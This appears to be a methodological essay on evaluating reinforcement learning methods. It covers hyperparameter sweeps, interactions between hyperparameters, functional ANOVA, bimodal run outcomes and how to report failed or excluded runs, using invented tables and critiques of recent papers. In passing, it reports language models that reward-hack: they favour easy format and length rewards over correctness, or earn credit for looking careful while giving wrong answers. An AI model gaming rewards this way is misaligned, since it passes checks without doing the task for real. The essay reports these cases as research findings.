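In the third figure, the best value lies at one end of the range. The true best value may lie outside the range, and the plot doesn't show how quickly performance falls on that side. The experimenter should extend the range unless the hyperparameter has a natural limit there. For instance, a method can't update something more often than once per training step.

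### Why a narrow range looks flat

The table below gives scores for two invented methods. Each reaches 0.80 at its best learning rate, and the columns show its score when the rate is too high or too low by a given factor.

| Factor away from the best value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving method | 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.78 | 0.755 | 0.72 | 0.675 | 0.62 |
| Delicate method | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

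A sweep from half to double the best value would show drops of 0.005 and 0.02 for the two methods. Few studies have enough runs to detect either drop, so both methods would appear insensitive. At a factor of 64 from the best value, one method still works while the other barely learns.

Both rows follow the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.80 - c\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the number of doublings away from the best value, and $c$ is 0.005 for the forgiving method and 0.02 for the delicate one. Because the drop grows with the square of the distance, halving the range in doublings makes the drop four times smaller. Something similar happens near the top of almost any smooth curve, since the slope at the top is zero. A cliff is the main exception, for example if training diverges just above the default learning rate. A narrow sweep around a well-tuned default is therefore a reasonable check for nearby cliffs,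 but a poor way to tell forgiving methods from delicate ones.

### The corner that a one-at-a-time sweep misses

Most published sweeps vary one hyperparameter at a time and keep the rest at their defaults. A hypothetical method has two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the number of passes the agent makes over each batch of experience before collecting more. The defaults are a learning rate of 0.0003 and 10 passes.

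| | 3 passes | 10 passes | 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

A one-at-a-time sweep covers only the middle row and the middle column, where scores stay between 0.76 and 0.80, so the paper would report that the method is robust to both hyperparameters. But with a learning rate of 0.001 and 30 passes, the score falls to 0.12. Raising either hyperparameter makes the policy move further on each batch, and the method can tolerate one such increase but not both. Raising them separately lowers the score by only 0.03 and 0.04, so a reader would have predicted a score of 0.73 for the combination.

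With more hyperparameters, a one-at-a-time sweep leaves out nearly all combinations. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts 16 hyperparameters for DQN and 25 for Rainbow. With three values for each hyperparameter, a one-at-a-time sweep of DQN tests 33 of about 43 million combinations. Most of the others would be uninteresting, but people who adapt a method to a new task often change several hyperparameters together, and the sweep doesn't test those combinations.

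Testing random joint settings is a partial remedy that takes little compute. If one combination in nine fails, as in the table, 20 random draws have about a 90% chance of including at least one failure. A one-at-a-time sweep through this default would never find the failure, however many runs it uses per point.

Researchers sometimes argue that their hyperparameters don't interact. If that were true, people could tune each one separately by simple hill-climbing, as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) points out. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, make this argument for a method that adds a bonus to the reward based on how the agent's state changes, and a penalty for forceful actions. They conclude that users can adjust the sizes of the bonus and the penalty independently, because a known theorem shows that this kind of bonus never changes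 which policy is optimal.

The theorem is about the best possible policy, whereas a sensitivity plot shows what an agent learns in limited time, and the bonus is meant to change how the agent learns. Both terms also go into the same reward, so the penalty size that trains best could well depend on the bonus size. A sweep over a small grid of both sizes would answer that question better than the proof does.

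### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyperparameter alone and how much comes from combinations. It usually uses a model fitted to scores at many settings to predict the scores in between. For each value of one hyperparameter, it averages the predicted score over all values of the others. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is that hyperparameter's share. The remaining variance comes from combinations of two or more hyperparameters.

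In the invented table, the nine scores average 0.70. The row averages, one for each learning rate, are 0.757, 0.783 and 0.560, and their variance is 0.0099. The total variance is 0.0428, so the learning rate alone accounts for 23% of it. The same calculation with the columns gives 24% for the number of passes. The remaining 53% comes from the interaction between the two, which the one-at-a-time sweep could not show.

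*Learning to Design RNA* (2018) applied this analysis to an agent that designs RNA molecules and learns with PPO. The learning rate and the exponent that shapes the reward were among the four most important hyperparameters. Fairly high learning rates did best on average, and the plot of the two together suggested raising the reward exponent along with the learning rate. The researchers call their sample highly biased because the data came from an automatic search for good settings, which sampled good regions much more densely than bad ones.

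A few disastrous settings can dominate a sensitivity analysis. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a study of ordinary supervised learning, found that the learning rate explained more of the variance in error than any other single hyperparameter, but that each explained very little on its own. Most of the variance came from the few combinations of several values that produced very high errors. The study recommends analyzing only the best settings to learn which hyperparameters matter where performance is reasonable. That is good advice for tuning, but a study of reliability needs to include the settings that fail badly.

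Readers who look only at the single shares can also underrate hyperparameters that act mainly in combination. *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values, which divide each joint effect among the hyperparameters involved. In the invented table, this would give each of the two about half of the variance. The researchers tuned only the two most important hyperparameters according to each method, and tuning went clearly better with the pair chosen by Shapley values.

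An importance score of either kind depends on the ranges that the experimenter chose, as a curve does. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also notes that such scores generally don't show whether to raise or lower a value, so it makes sense to look at them together with the curves.

### Hyperparameter landscapes

A landscape study tries to map how performance varies across the whole space of several hyperparameters. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) did this at several points during training in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*. They spread settings evenly through the space, trained several seeds at each, and fitted surfaces to the returns. One surface follows the interquartile mean (IQM), and two others mark the lower and upper bounds that contain 95% of the returns. The lower surface is the most useful for judging reliability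 because it shows how low returns fall in unlucky runs.

They then picked the policy with the best final performance, started every setting in the next phase of training from it, and mapped the surface again. The surfaces changed strongly over time for DQN, PPO and SAC (a widely used method for controlling simulated robots), so a sensitivity plot made after a short training budget may not hold for a longer one. However, the later surfaces show what happens if someone switches to a new setting partway through training, which isn't the same as using that setting from the start.

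The study also includes a simple way to spot joint effects, which is to draw a separate curve for one hyperparameter at each combination of the others. If the curves are roughly parallel, there is little interaction. In the invented table, the three learning-rate curves nearly meet at 0.0003, but at 0.001 the curve for 30 passes is far below the other two. Drawing all three curves takes nine settings, compared with five for the one-at-a-time sweep.

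### When the average describes almost no run

Mohan and colleagues also tested whether the returns at each setting form one cluster or several. A sweep in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) shows why this is worth checking. RE-SAC is a variant of SAC that uses a group of networks to estimate returns. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang varied five hyperparameters one at a time on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with five seeds per setting, which is a larger sweep than many papers report.

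On Ant, the standard deviation is larger than the mean in 17 of the 24 settings that produced a number (training diverged with only two networks). In 12 of those 17, it is almost exactly twice the mean, as happens when one of five seeds scores well and the other four score zero. If that one seed scores 25,000, the mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 10,000, using the formula that divides by the number of runs. One setting in the table has a mean of 5,059 and a standard deviation of 10,138. Zhang and colleagues confirm that several settings had returns above 20,000 for some seeds and near zero for others.

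A curve through these means mostly tracks how many of the five seeds happened to succeed at each setting. One hyperparameter sets how strongly the method pulls its networks back toward a fixed reference point. The mean is 2,914 at a strength of 0.5 and about four times as high, 12,092, at 1.0. The means and standard deviations fit one success in five runs at 0.5 and three in five at 1.0. If both strengths had the same chance of success, four successes in ten runs would be divided at least that unevenly about half the time.

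The sweep does contain one clear result. Another hyperparameter sets how far each network learns from its own estimates, as opposed to the lowest estimate in the group:

| Weight on own estimate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 14,045 ± 3,087 | 8,929 ± 6,971 | 5,375 ± 6,876 | 4,564 ± 9,154 | −11 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,199 ± 4,128 | 8,170 ± 1,977 | 12,311 ± 3,250 | 13,157 ± 2,978 | 16,609 ± 5,711 |

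As the hyperparameter increases, performance falls steadily on Ant and rises steadily on HalfCheetah, so someone who tuned it on one robot would get nearly the worst result on the other. Five seeds were enough to show that the method is sensitive to this hyperparameter.

The HalfCheetah results are too noisy to show that the method is insensitive to the number of networks. It scored 16,356 with 5 networks and 16,487 with 20, which looks flat. But the standard deviations are 3,995 and 2,803, so the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5,000 points either way, or roughly 30% of the score.

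The five sweeps also differ in what they held fixed. If they had all started from the same setting, that setting's score would appear in every sweep, but no score on Ant appears twice. Zhang and colleagues explain that each sweep starts from its own archived recipe, and that these recipes differ from the one used for the main results. On both robots, every score in the sweeps is below the score in the main results (16,273 on Ant and 19,661 on HalfCheetah). The sweeps therefore don't directly show how changing the main recipe affects performance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that they do, and they describe the table as evidence of a trade-off under their protocol.

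### When the default is the best point on every curve

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) train language models on several rewards at once. For mathematics, the model is rewarded for correct answers, the right format and keeping within a length limit. When the reward weights are fixed, the model tends to learn the easy format and length rewards and neglect correctness. Their method, AMRP, adjusts these weights during training to favour rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

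The paper varies four hyperparameters one at a time, for a total of 12 settings including the default. The default had the highest average accuracy, 60.72%, and the others ranged from 54.45% to 59.09%. The paper concludes that the method is robust across the tested ranges and doesn't rely on narrow tuning.

The table supports only one of the two claims in this conclusion, that AMRP beats its rivals whatever the setting. Even the worst setting is 3.30 points above the best rival, which scored 51.15%. The other claim is that the choice of setting matters little, but the default leads that rival by 9.57 points, so changing a single hyperparameter can remove about two thirds of the gain.

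A default at the top of all four curves also needs an explanation. If all 12 settings were equally good, the default would come out on top by luck one time in 12. It may really be the best setting. But if the researchers chose it because it scored well on these same benchmarks, luck probably inflated its score somewhat. Rerunning the default and its nearest competitors with fresh seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

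The table gives no spread, and the paper's main results come from single runs. The ablation provides a hint about the size of the noise, because removing a component can amount to setting its hyperparameter to zero. AMRP has a term that gives more weight to unstable rewards, and λ controls its strength. Adding the ablation result to the sweep gives this curve:

| λ | 0 (term removed) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
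|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 56.25 | 55.38 | 54.45 | 57.49 | 60.72 | 56.99 |

Either a little of this term is worse than none and only a particular amount helps, which would make the method sensitive to λ, or differences of a few points are within the noise. If they are within the noise, the sweep can't show that the default is better than its neighbours, and the 4.47-point loss in the ablation is uncertain too.

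The average also doesn't show where the variation comes from. Across the 12 settings, accuracy on MATH-500, the largest set of problems, stays between 84.8% and 86.8%, but accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, ranges from 20.0% to 33.3%. The 960 AIME test items are 30 problems repeated 32 times, and the repeats add little information because the model always picks its most likely next word. Solving one more AIME problem raises the three-benchmark average by about 1.1 points, and the default leads the runner-up by 1.63 points.

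Yuan and colleagues use other values of λ on other tasks. On two of those tasks they set it to 0.5, the worst value in the mathematics sweep. A user can't learn from a sweep on mathematics alone how much accuracy they'd lose by keeping the mathematics default on a new task.

### A claim that matches its sweep

*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) is more careful about what its sweep supports. Its method trains robot-control models partly on simulated experience, and uses less of it when the simulator seems unreliable. The researchers varied how sharply trust falls as the simulator's errors grow, and how much emphasis is placed on the simulator predicting task progress. Halving or doubling each hyperparameter from its default changed the average success rate by at most 1.4 points from 79.7%. They note that they changed the hyperparameters one at a time,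 so the result doesn't imply robustness to arbitrary joint changes.

That caution is warranted because the two hyperparameters probably interact. The second affects how accurately the simulator predicts progress, and errors in those predictions affect the trust that the first controls. Testing four more settings would complete the three-by-three grid, including all its corners.

The range is also narrow, as in the invented example where a robust method and a sensitive one looked alike. The paper doesn't include a table for the sweep or the number of runs per setting. In its main comparison, the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across three seeds. If the sweep used one run per setting, differences of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

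The paper reports that every setting stayed at least 1.8 points above a comparison method, which scored 76.2%. It also reports a drop of at most 1.4 points from 79.7%, which leaves at least 78.3%, a margin of 2.1 points. The two statements are compatible, but a reader can't tell where the 1.8 comes from, and a table would help.

### What a flat curve supports

A researcher can show that a method is sensitive with just two plausible settings whose results reliably differ, such as those at the two ends of the table above for RE-SAC on Ant. Insensitivity is harder to show because the researcher has to rule out a large drop anywhere in the range, including between the tested values. If the claim is about the method as a whole, they also have to rule out such a drop when other hyperparameters change.

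Patterson and colleagues had the same difficulty with a claim about failure. They added momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, to a classic learning rule called TD, and tested it on a problem where TD is known to diverge. With momentum at 0.9, it diverged with every seed they tried. That was good evidence about 0.9, but not about 0.1 or 0.99. Supporting the claim that it always diverges would take a dense sweep of momentum values with many seeds, and even then some untested value might work. A claim that an algorithm works at every reasonable value needs the same kind of evidence.

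More runs help only if the researcher has decided how large a drop would matter. A test that finds no significant difference between two points may have had too few runs. A stronger approach is to set a tolerance, such as 5% of the default's score, and show that the confidence interval for the drop stays within it at every point. If a flat curve passes this test, the researcher can claim, for example, that on this task, with everything else at its default, changing the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.003 lowers the average return by at most 5%. This is useful to someone who plans to keep the other defaults, but they can't infer from it how often a single run will fail, because the average can stay level while the spread grows.

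A steep curve can make a method look more fragile than it is. In the two-hyperparameter table, performance collapses at a learning rate of 0.001 with 30 passes, but barely changes across the same sweep with 10 passes. Someone who saw only the first curve might call the method delicate when it mainly needs the two values to be set together. A narrow peak may also be harmless in practice if it stays in the same place on every task, because one default would then work for all of them.

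## How to count runs that fail to converge

A run fails if it diverges numerically, collapses after learning, never learns, or stops before its planned end. Before averaging their results, researchers have to decide whether to count such a run and, if so, what score to give it. That decision can change which method ranks first, and it determines whether readers can find out how often a method fails.

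### Types of failed run

| Type | What the researcher sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical divergence | Losses or weights grow until the program produces infinities or "not a number" | The method is unstable at this setting, often because its updates are too large |
| Late collapse | Return rises, then falls and stays low | The method can learn the task but may not keep what it learned |
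| Never learning | Return stays close to its starting level | The agent found no useful reward, or settled early on a bad habit |
| Crash | The program ends with an error | Perhaps only a fault in the software or hardware, unless the agent's behaviour triggered it |
| Early stop | A person or a time limit ends the run | Little about the final score, though the reason for stopping may be informative |

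Late collapse is easy to miss because a shorter run would have looked like a success. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action, on recordings of people playing a lunar-landing game. A planner then chose its actions by simulating them in the model. The planner's return collapsed in five of eight training runs with identical code and different seeds. It did not collapse in any run with the same eight seeds on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task. The 95% interval for the failure rate on the landing game is 24% to 91%, so the study shows that collapse is common there, but eight runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

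The model's prediction error on held-out recordings, one of the usual warning signs, kept falling while the planner got worse. In one run the smoothed return peaked at 99 and then averaged −32 over the last ten checkpoints, so reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden the collapse. The same seed on a newer graphics card peaked at 168 and ended at 158. Smolyanskiy and Shock had earlier proposed a measure that seemed to track the collapse and had a correlation of −0.71 with the return in a single run. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

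A run that seems to have learned nothing may have learned the wrong thing. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained agents to solve equations one algebraic step at a time. With 10,000 training equations, every run ended with a test accuracy of either at least 0.27 or at most 0.10. The agents in the low-scoring runs did solve equations during training, but at least 85% of those came from the easiest class, and on new equations the agents mostly repeated the same one or two steps. The training log therefore suggests that the problem was the mix of equations. From the test score alone, a reader might conclude that the agents needed more training or a larger network.

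Crashes are the hardest to classify. Two of O'Keeffe's runs ended when the algebra software hit a number too large to represent. O'Keeffe counts them as failures, though they sound like software faults, because both agents had already stalled. O'Keeffe reports the success rate both with these runs (six in eight) and without them (six in six).

A run that stops early is scored after less training than planned. In another of O'Keeffe's experiments, one of five runs stopped after 1.95 million of its 3 million steps, with an accuracy of 0.47. The average accuracy is 0.79 with that run and about 0.87 without it, but the average for five complete runs is unknown.

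Sometimes a researcher can test whether infrastructure caused a failure. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers ran into the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Although this was only one repeat, it is decent evidence that the limit was not the root cause. Verma blames the reward, which gave the model credit for looking like a careful researcher even when its answers were wrong.

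### Runs that split into two groups

Suppose that DQN learns Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of runs end with a return near 20, which means that the pole falls almost at once, and 30% end near 250. The mean return is

$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 250 = 89$$

and no run scores anything like it. The median is 20 and the interquartile mean (IQM) is about 43, so three standard averages give three very different impressions of the same runs. Now suppose that a new component raises the share of successful runs from 30% to 40% and changes nothing else. The mean goes up to 112, an improvement of 26%. A reader would probably imagine agents that balance the pole for 26% longer, although the successful agents are no better than before.

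Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The most common final return was about −450, and a smaller group did much better, at about −250. The mean was about −425, so if every run belonged to one of those two groups, roughly one in eight would be in the better one.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found a wider gap in a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent, a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the agent almost never clicked the filter for remote jobs. They trained it to do so with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation, then measured how often it made the right click on screenshots from new attempts. Over ten training runs, the scores clustered around 0.09 and 0.80.

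Sahu and Pandey write that the dip test, a standard test for multiple peaks, rejects a single peak, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With only five runs, it was 0.38. A comparison of fitted curves favoured two clusters over one, so two peaks are likely but not certain. Either way, the method effectively failed in three of the ten runs, which scored below 0.10.

They put 40% of runs in the lower cluster, but elsewhere give the chance of failure as about 30%, perhaps because of those three runs. With ten runs the difference hardly matters, because three failures are compatible with a failure rate from 7% to 65%, and four with 12% to 74%. They also argue that the mean is the wrong summary here and instead report an IQM of 0.56, which also lies in the gap between the clusters. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, which includes both failures and successes when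 this many runs fail. A plot of all ten scores would be more useful than either average.

An earlier draft of the paper concluded from one or two bad runs that training could not teach the agent this click at all. But in the five runs of the main experiment, the same training method scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

The number of failures researchers see also depends on what they vary between runs. When Sahu and Pandey collected fresh training data for each run, three in ten scored below 0.10. When they drew the data for every run from one batch, none of the 24 runs did. Changing the seed while reusing the data would have made the method look far more reliable than it is for someone who has to collect their own data.

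### Two methods, two winners

In a hypothetical comparison with ten runs per method, Method A scores 100 in eight runs and 0 in the other two, while Method B scores 85 in all ten.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all runs | 80 | 85 |
| Mean without failed runs | 100 | 85 |
| Median | 100 | 85 |
| IQM | 100 | 85 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0 | 85 |
| Failed runs | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

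B has the higher mean, but A scores higher if the researcher drops the failures or reports the median or IQM. The IQM doesn't change until more than a quarter of the runs fail, and the median doesn't change until about half do. Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM on a single environment for this reason. They saw rare disasters with DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In a cliff-walking task, for example, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff.

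Which method is better depends on the user. Someone who can train five agents, test them and keep the best should prefer A, because if each run has a 20% chance of failing, all five fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. Someone who has to train a single agent on a real machine would probably choose B. A fair comparison would also account for the first person's need for five training runs and a test that identifies failures before the agent is used.

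A second complication is that "failure" needs a threshold. O'Keeffe compared the standard equation solver with a version that practises more on the classes where it is making progress. O'Keeffe counted a run as successful if its test accuracy reached 0.2, and reported averages over all runs and over successful ones:

| Version | Successful runs | Mean of all runs | Mean of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
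| Standard | 3 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive practice | 6 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

A reader can use both averages to work out where the improvement came from. If adaptive practice had only raised the success rate from 60% to 75%, the overall mean would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.36. If it had only improved the successful runs, the mean would have reached about 0.5. So most of the gain comes from better successful runs rather than fewer stalls. The three successful standard runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.83 with a mean of 0.47, so the third scored about 0.3. With a success threshold of 0.5, only one of the five standard runs would have counted as a success, while six of the eight adaptive practice runs still would have.

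O'Keeffe says that the difference in success rates is not statistically significant and calls adaptive practice a candidate fix. Another reason for caution is that O'Keeffe chose this version for extra runs because all three of its first runs had succeeded. That implies that three of the five later runs succeeded, the same rate as the standard version. O'Keeffe suggests that a firm claim would need at least 20 runs of each version, but if the true rates were 60% and 75%, a study would need about 150 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

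### What a clean record can rule out

If a method fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 10% and five runs, this is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. An experiment with five seeds would therefore show no failures 59% of the time, even if every run is reported honestly.

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be after a clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

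$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs | Chance of missing a 10% failure rate | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% |

For more than a few runs, $3/n$ approximates the bound well. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, which is feasible on a small control task but not with most large models.

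A few failures don't give a precise rate either. For two failures in ten runs, the exact 95% interval goes from about 3% to 56%, so method A's results are consistent with failing once in 30 runs or every other run. They also don't show that A fails more often than B. If two of the 20 runs fail and both methods have the same failure rate, both failures will come from the same method about half the time.

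Rare failures also make confidence intervals around the mean less reliable. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. About 5% of runs do very badly, and ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these. In their example, all ten runs went well, so the estimated mean was too high and the estimated spread too small. Four of the intervals they drew around that estimate missed the true mean. They found that about 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval in this case, but that may be optimistic, since 20 runs still have a 36% chance of including no failures.

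### Exclusion rules

A diverged run often returns NaN ("not a number") instead of a usable score, and averaging NaN with any other scores gives NaN. Many researchers therefore remove such runs before averaging. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares tuned with untuned performance, used 200 runs per setting and averaged those left after filtering.

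A typical filter might drop every setting at which more than 10% of runs diverge, then average the surviving runs at the other settings. This is how it would work on an invented sweep of learning rates:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that diverge | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean of surviving runs | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | none |
| Mean with diverged runs scored as 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0 |

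The filter drops the learning rates 0.004 and 0.008 and keeps 0.002, which then looks best with a score of 0.82. But one run in ten at 0.002 would diverge. If diverged runs score 0, the best learning rate is 0.001.

The filter is a sensible compromise for a study meant to find good settings. The filtered average measures how well a setting performs when training doesn't diverge, among settings where it rarely does. With the 10% limit, the reported mean can be at most a ninth higher than the mean over all runs, if a diverged run counts as 0. Without any limit, 0.004 would have looked best, with a score of 0.85 and a 40% failure rate.

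The filter is less suitable for a claim about reliability. Suppose it drops 5% of one method's settings and 60% of another's. If the best remaining settings score the same, the two methods could have identical results, although a user who picks a setting at random would find the first much easier to train. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of settings and runs that the filter removed.

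The filter also drops runs that diverge but keeps runs that never learn, because those still have an ordinary low score. If two methods both score 0.82 in successful runs and fail 10% of the time, one by diverging and the other by never learning, the first scores 0.82 after filtering and the second about 0.74, even though the two failures are equally bad for a user.

### When it is fair to leave a run out

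Researchers are justified in excluding a run if something unrelated to the method ended it, such as a power cut or a full disk, and if they would have excluded it whatever its score. They should apply the same rule to every method in the comparison and report how many runs they excluded and why.

Before training their agent, Sahu and Pandey tested it on eight kinds of website. On one of them, an infrastructure fault ended all six attempts after about 45 seconds, before the agent had made any decisions worth analyzing. They excluded the site but kept it in the results table with a note. Scoring those attempts as zeros would have counted the infrastructure fault as a failure by the agent.

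Excluding failed runs can also be fair when the question is only about successful ones. O'Keeffe tested whether agents had learned when to change variables in an equation by comparing their choices with simple rules. Five of the eight agents had learned to solve equations and three had stalled. The stalled agents solved almost nothing under any rule, so including them would have shown little about timing, and O'Keeffe reports them in a separate table. But for a user starting a new run, the average accuracy over all eight agents, about 0.47, is a better guide than the average of 0.73 among the five that learned.

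Patterson and colleagues warn against deleting a diverged run or replacing it with a different seed. They contrast this with rat experiments, where researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no equivalent knowledge to justify removing an agent.

They also show how much selecting seeds can change a result. When they tried to reproduce published results for SAC on HalfCheetah, their 30 runs varied much more than the original five. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds brought the curves much closer to the published ones. They call this bad practice and did it only as a test. The test shows that a reader couldn't tell from the published curves whether the original researchers had selected their seeds, though it doesn't show that they did.

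Rerunning a crashed run with the same seed is more defensible, though not completely safe. O'Keeffe reports doing this for two ablation runs. One had crashed after 96 seconds, so replacing it could introduce little bias. The other had finished about 2.8 million of its 3 million steps when the algebra software failed on very large coefficients. If some learned behaviours produce larger coefficients, agents with those behaviours are more likely to crash, and replacing them changes the sample. The repeat was also effectively a new draw. When O'Keeffe repeated other runs with the same seed, their accuracy differed by 0.079 on average and by up to 0.253.

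### Reporting failures alongside the score

The simplest remedy is to report the failure rate beside the mean, with the failure rate's interval and the definition of failure. "Mean 80; 2 of 10 runs scored below 10 (95% interval for the failure rate, 3% to 56%)" takes one line and describes method A far better than any average. With only a few runs, plotting each score as a dot is even better.

Researchers can assign a floor score to diverged runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest using the worst possible performance, but only if the researcher knows that bad performance caused the failure, since an agent might also break an environment by playing it too well. The choice of floor affects the result. If one run in five diverges and the others average 100, the mean is 80 with a floor of 0 and 60 with a floor of −100. Careful researchers would fix the floor before training and check whether another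 reasonable value changes the ranking of methods.

Some environments impose an unstated floor on returns. In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. Many versions end an episode after 200 steps, so the worst possible return is −200. If nine agents take 150 steps and one never reaches the goal, their average return is −155. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the same failure would bring the average to −1,135. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made its average return look better and its runs look more alike.

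Another option is the lower-tail average, which is the mean of the worst 5% or 10% of runs and is known in finance as conditional value at risk. Chan, Fishman and colleagues use it across runs together with the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Method A's 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100, so its interquartile range is zero and it appears as consistent as B, but its lower-tail average is 0. The main drawback of the lower-tail average is that it needs many runs, since the worst 5% of ten runs is half a run.

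Chan and colleagues also measure instability within a run. For each point on the learning curve, they calculate the drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen from its highest level so far, and they average the worst of these falls. A run that collapses late has a large drawdown even if its best checkpoint is excellent. In the world-model run that peaked at 99 and ended at −32, the drawdown was about 131 points. Two other measures cover sudden drops between consecutive evaluations and ordinary fluctuation around the trend. These measures work even with a single run, but they can't identify a run that never learned, because its performance never rose enough to fall.

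### Ablations with missing or failed runs

Failed runs can account for most of the difference in an ablation even when its table doesn't show them. O'Keeffe's equation solver originally included a small penalty for repeating the previous action. With the penalty, three runs scored 0.844, 0.094 and 0.531, for a mean of 0.490. Without it, the same seeds scored 0.875, 0.875 and 0.922, for a mean of 0.891. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the second seed, which had stalled with the penalty. The individual scores suggest that the penalty made some runs fail and barely affected others, whereas a reader who saw only the means might think it made every agent much worse. Three seeds are too few to be sure of either.

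Verma's ablations of the search agent's reward include runs that never finished. Verma labels each ablation with its status and the strength of its evidence. Four changes to the reward's structure are labeled "done", including one that Verma stopped around step 600 after the agent collapsed. Of the three tests that removed a single part of the reward, one ran out of memory around step 618, one is paused at step 250, and one hasn't started.

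This is much better than omitting the unfinished tests, which would lead readers to assume that every part had passed. The ratings are still generous in places. Verma calls the evidence from the out-of-memory run "moderate" and says that the part it removed, a reward for basing answers on the documents found, appears essential. But running out of memory doesn't show that accuracy would have fallen. Without the reward, the model might have written longer answers that used more memory, or the job might have been too large for the machine. To support the claim, Verma could compare the run with the full method at the same step, then repeat the run with more memory. The labels also omit the number of runs, so "done" shows that training ended but not whether it was repeated.

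### Failures at the edge of a sweep

Some failures in a hyperparameter sweep are useful because they show where the usable range ends. Almost every method diverges if the learning rate is high enough, so divergence at the top of the range doesn't count against the method. If no runs fail, that limit remains unknown. In the previous section's sweep of RE-SAC, for instance, training diverged with two networks, so users know not to use so few. Omitting that result would have made the whole range look safe.

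Robustness depends on how far the default is from the edge of the usable region. In the invented sweep above, where the default is 0.001, 10% of runs fail at twice the default and every run fails at eight times the default. The edge depends on how many failures the user can accept. Someone who can restart failed runs might go up to 0.002, while someone with one attempt should stay at 0.001 or below.

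Small samples tend to make the range of stable learning rates look wider than it is. With five runs at each learning rate, the sweep would show no failures more than half the time at 0.002, and still about 8% of the time at 0.004, even though 40% of runs diverge there. Extra runs are therefore more useful near the first learning rate that fails than divided evenly over the range. Testing values between 0.001 and 0.004 would also show whether the failure rate climbs gradually or jumps.

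Showing that a method always diverges takes much more evidence than one edge; it takes a dense sweep with many seeds, as the previous section explained for TD learning with momentum. If all thirty runs at a momentum of 0.9 diverged, that would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of runs diverge at that value. A stable region could still lie between any two tested values, and if the learning rate also affects stability, the sweep has to cover combinations of momentum and learning rate. Only a proof can rule out a stable region completely, as one has for ordinary TD on the same problem.

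Papers often rely on an unstated claim that a method fails. A researcher who says that a new method fixes a failure in an older one is claiming both that the old method fails and that the new one doesn't. Patterson and colleagues point out that the claim about the new method can be much easier to support, because one working setting is enough to show that it can avoid the failure. Showing that the old method fails requires a thorough search for settings at which it works. Researchers usually know their own method better and have spent longer tuning it, so without a deliberate effort they search more settings for the new method than for the old one, which needs the search more.

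## Performance with and without tuning

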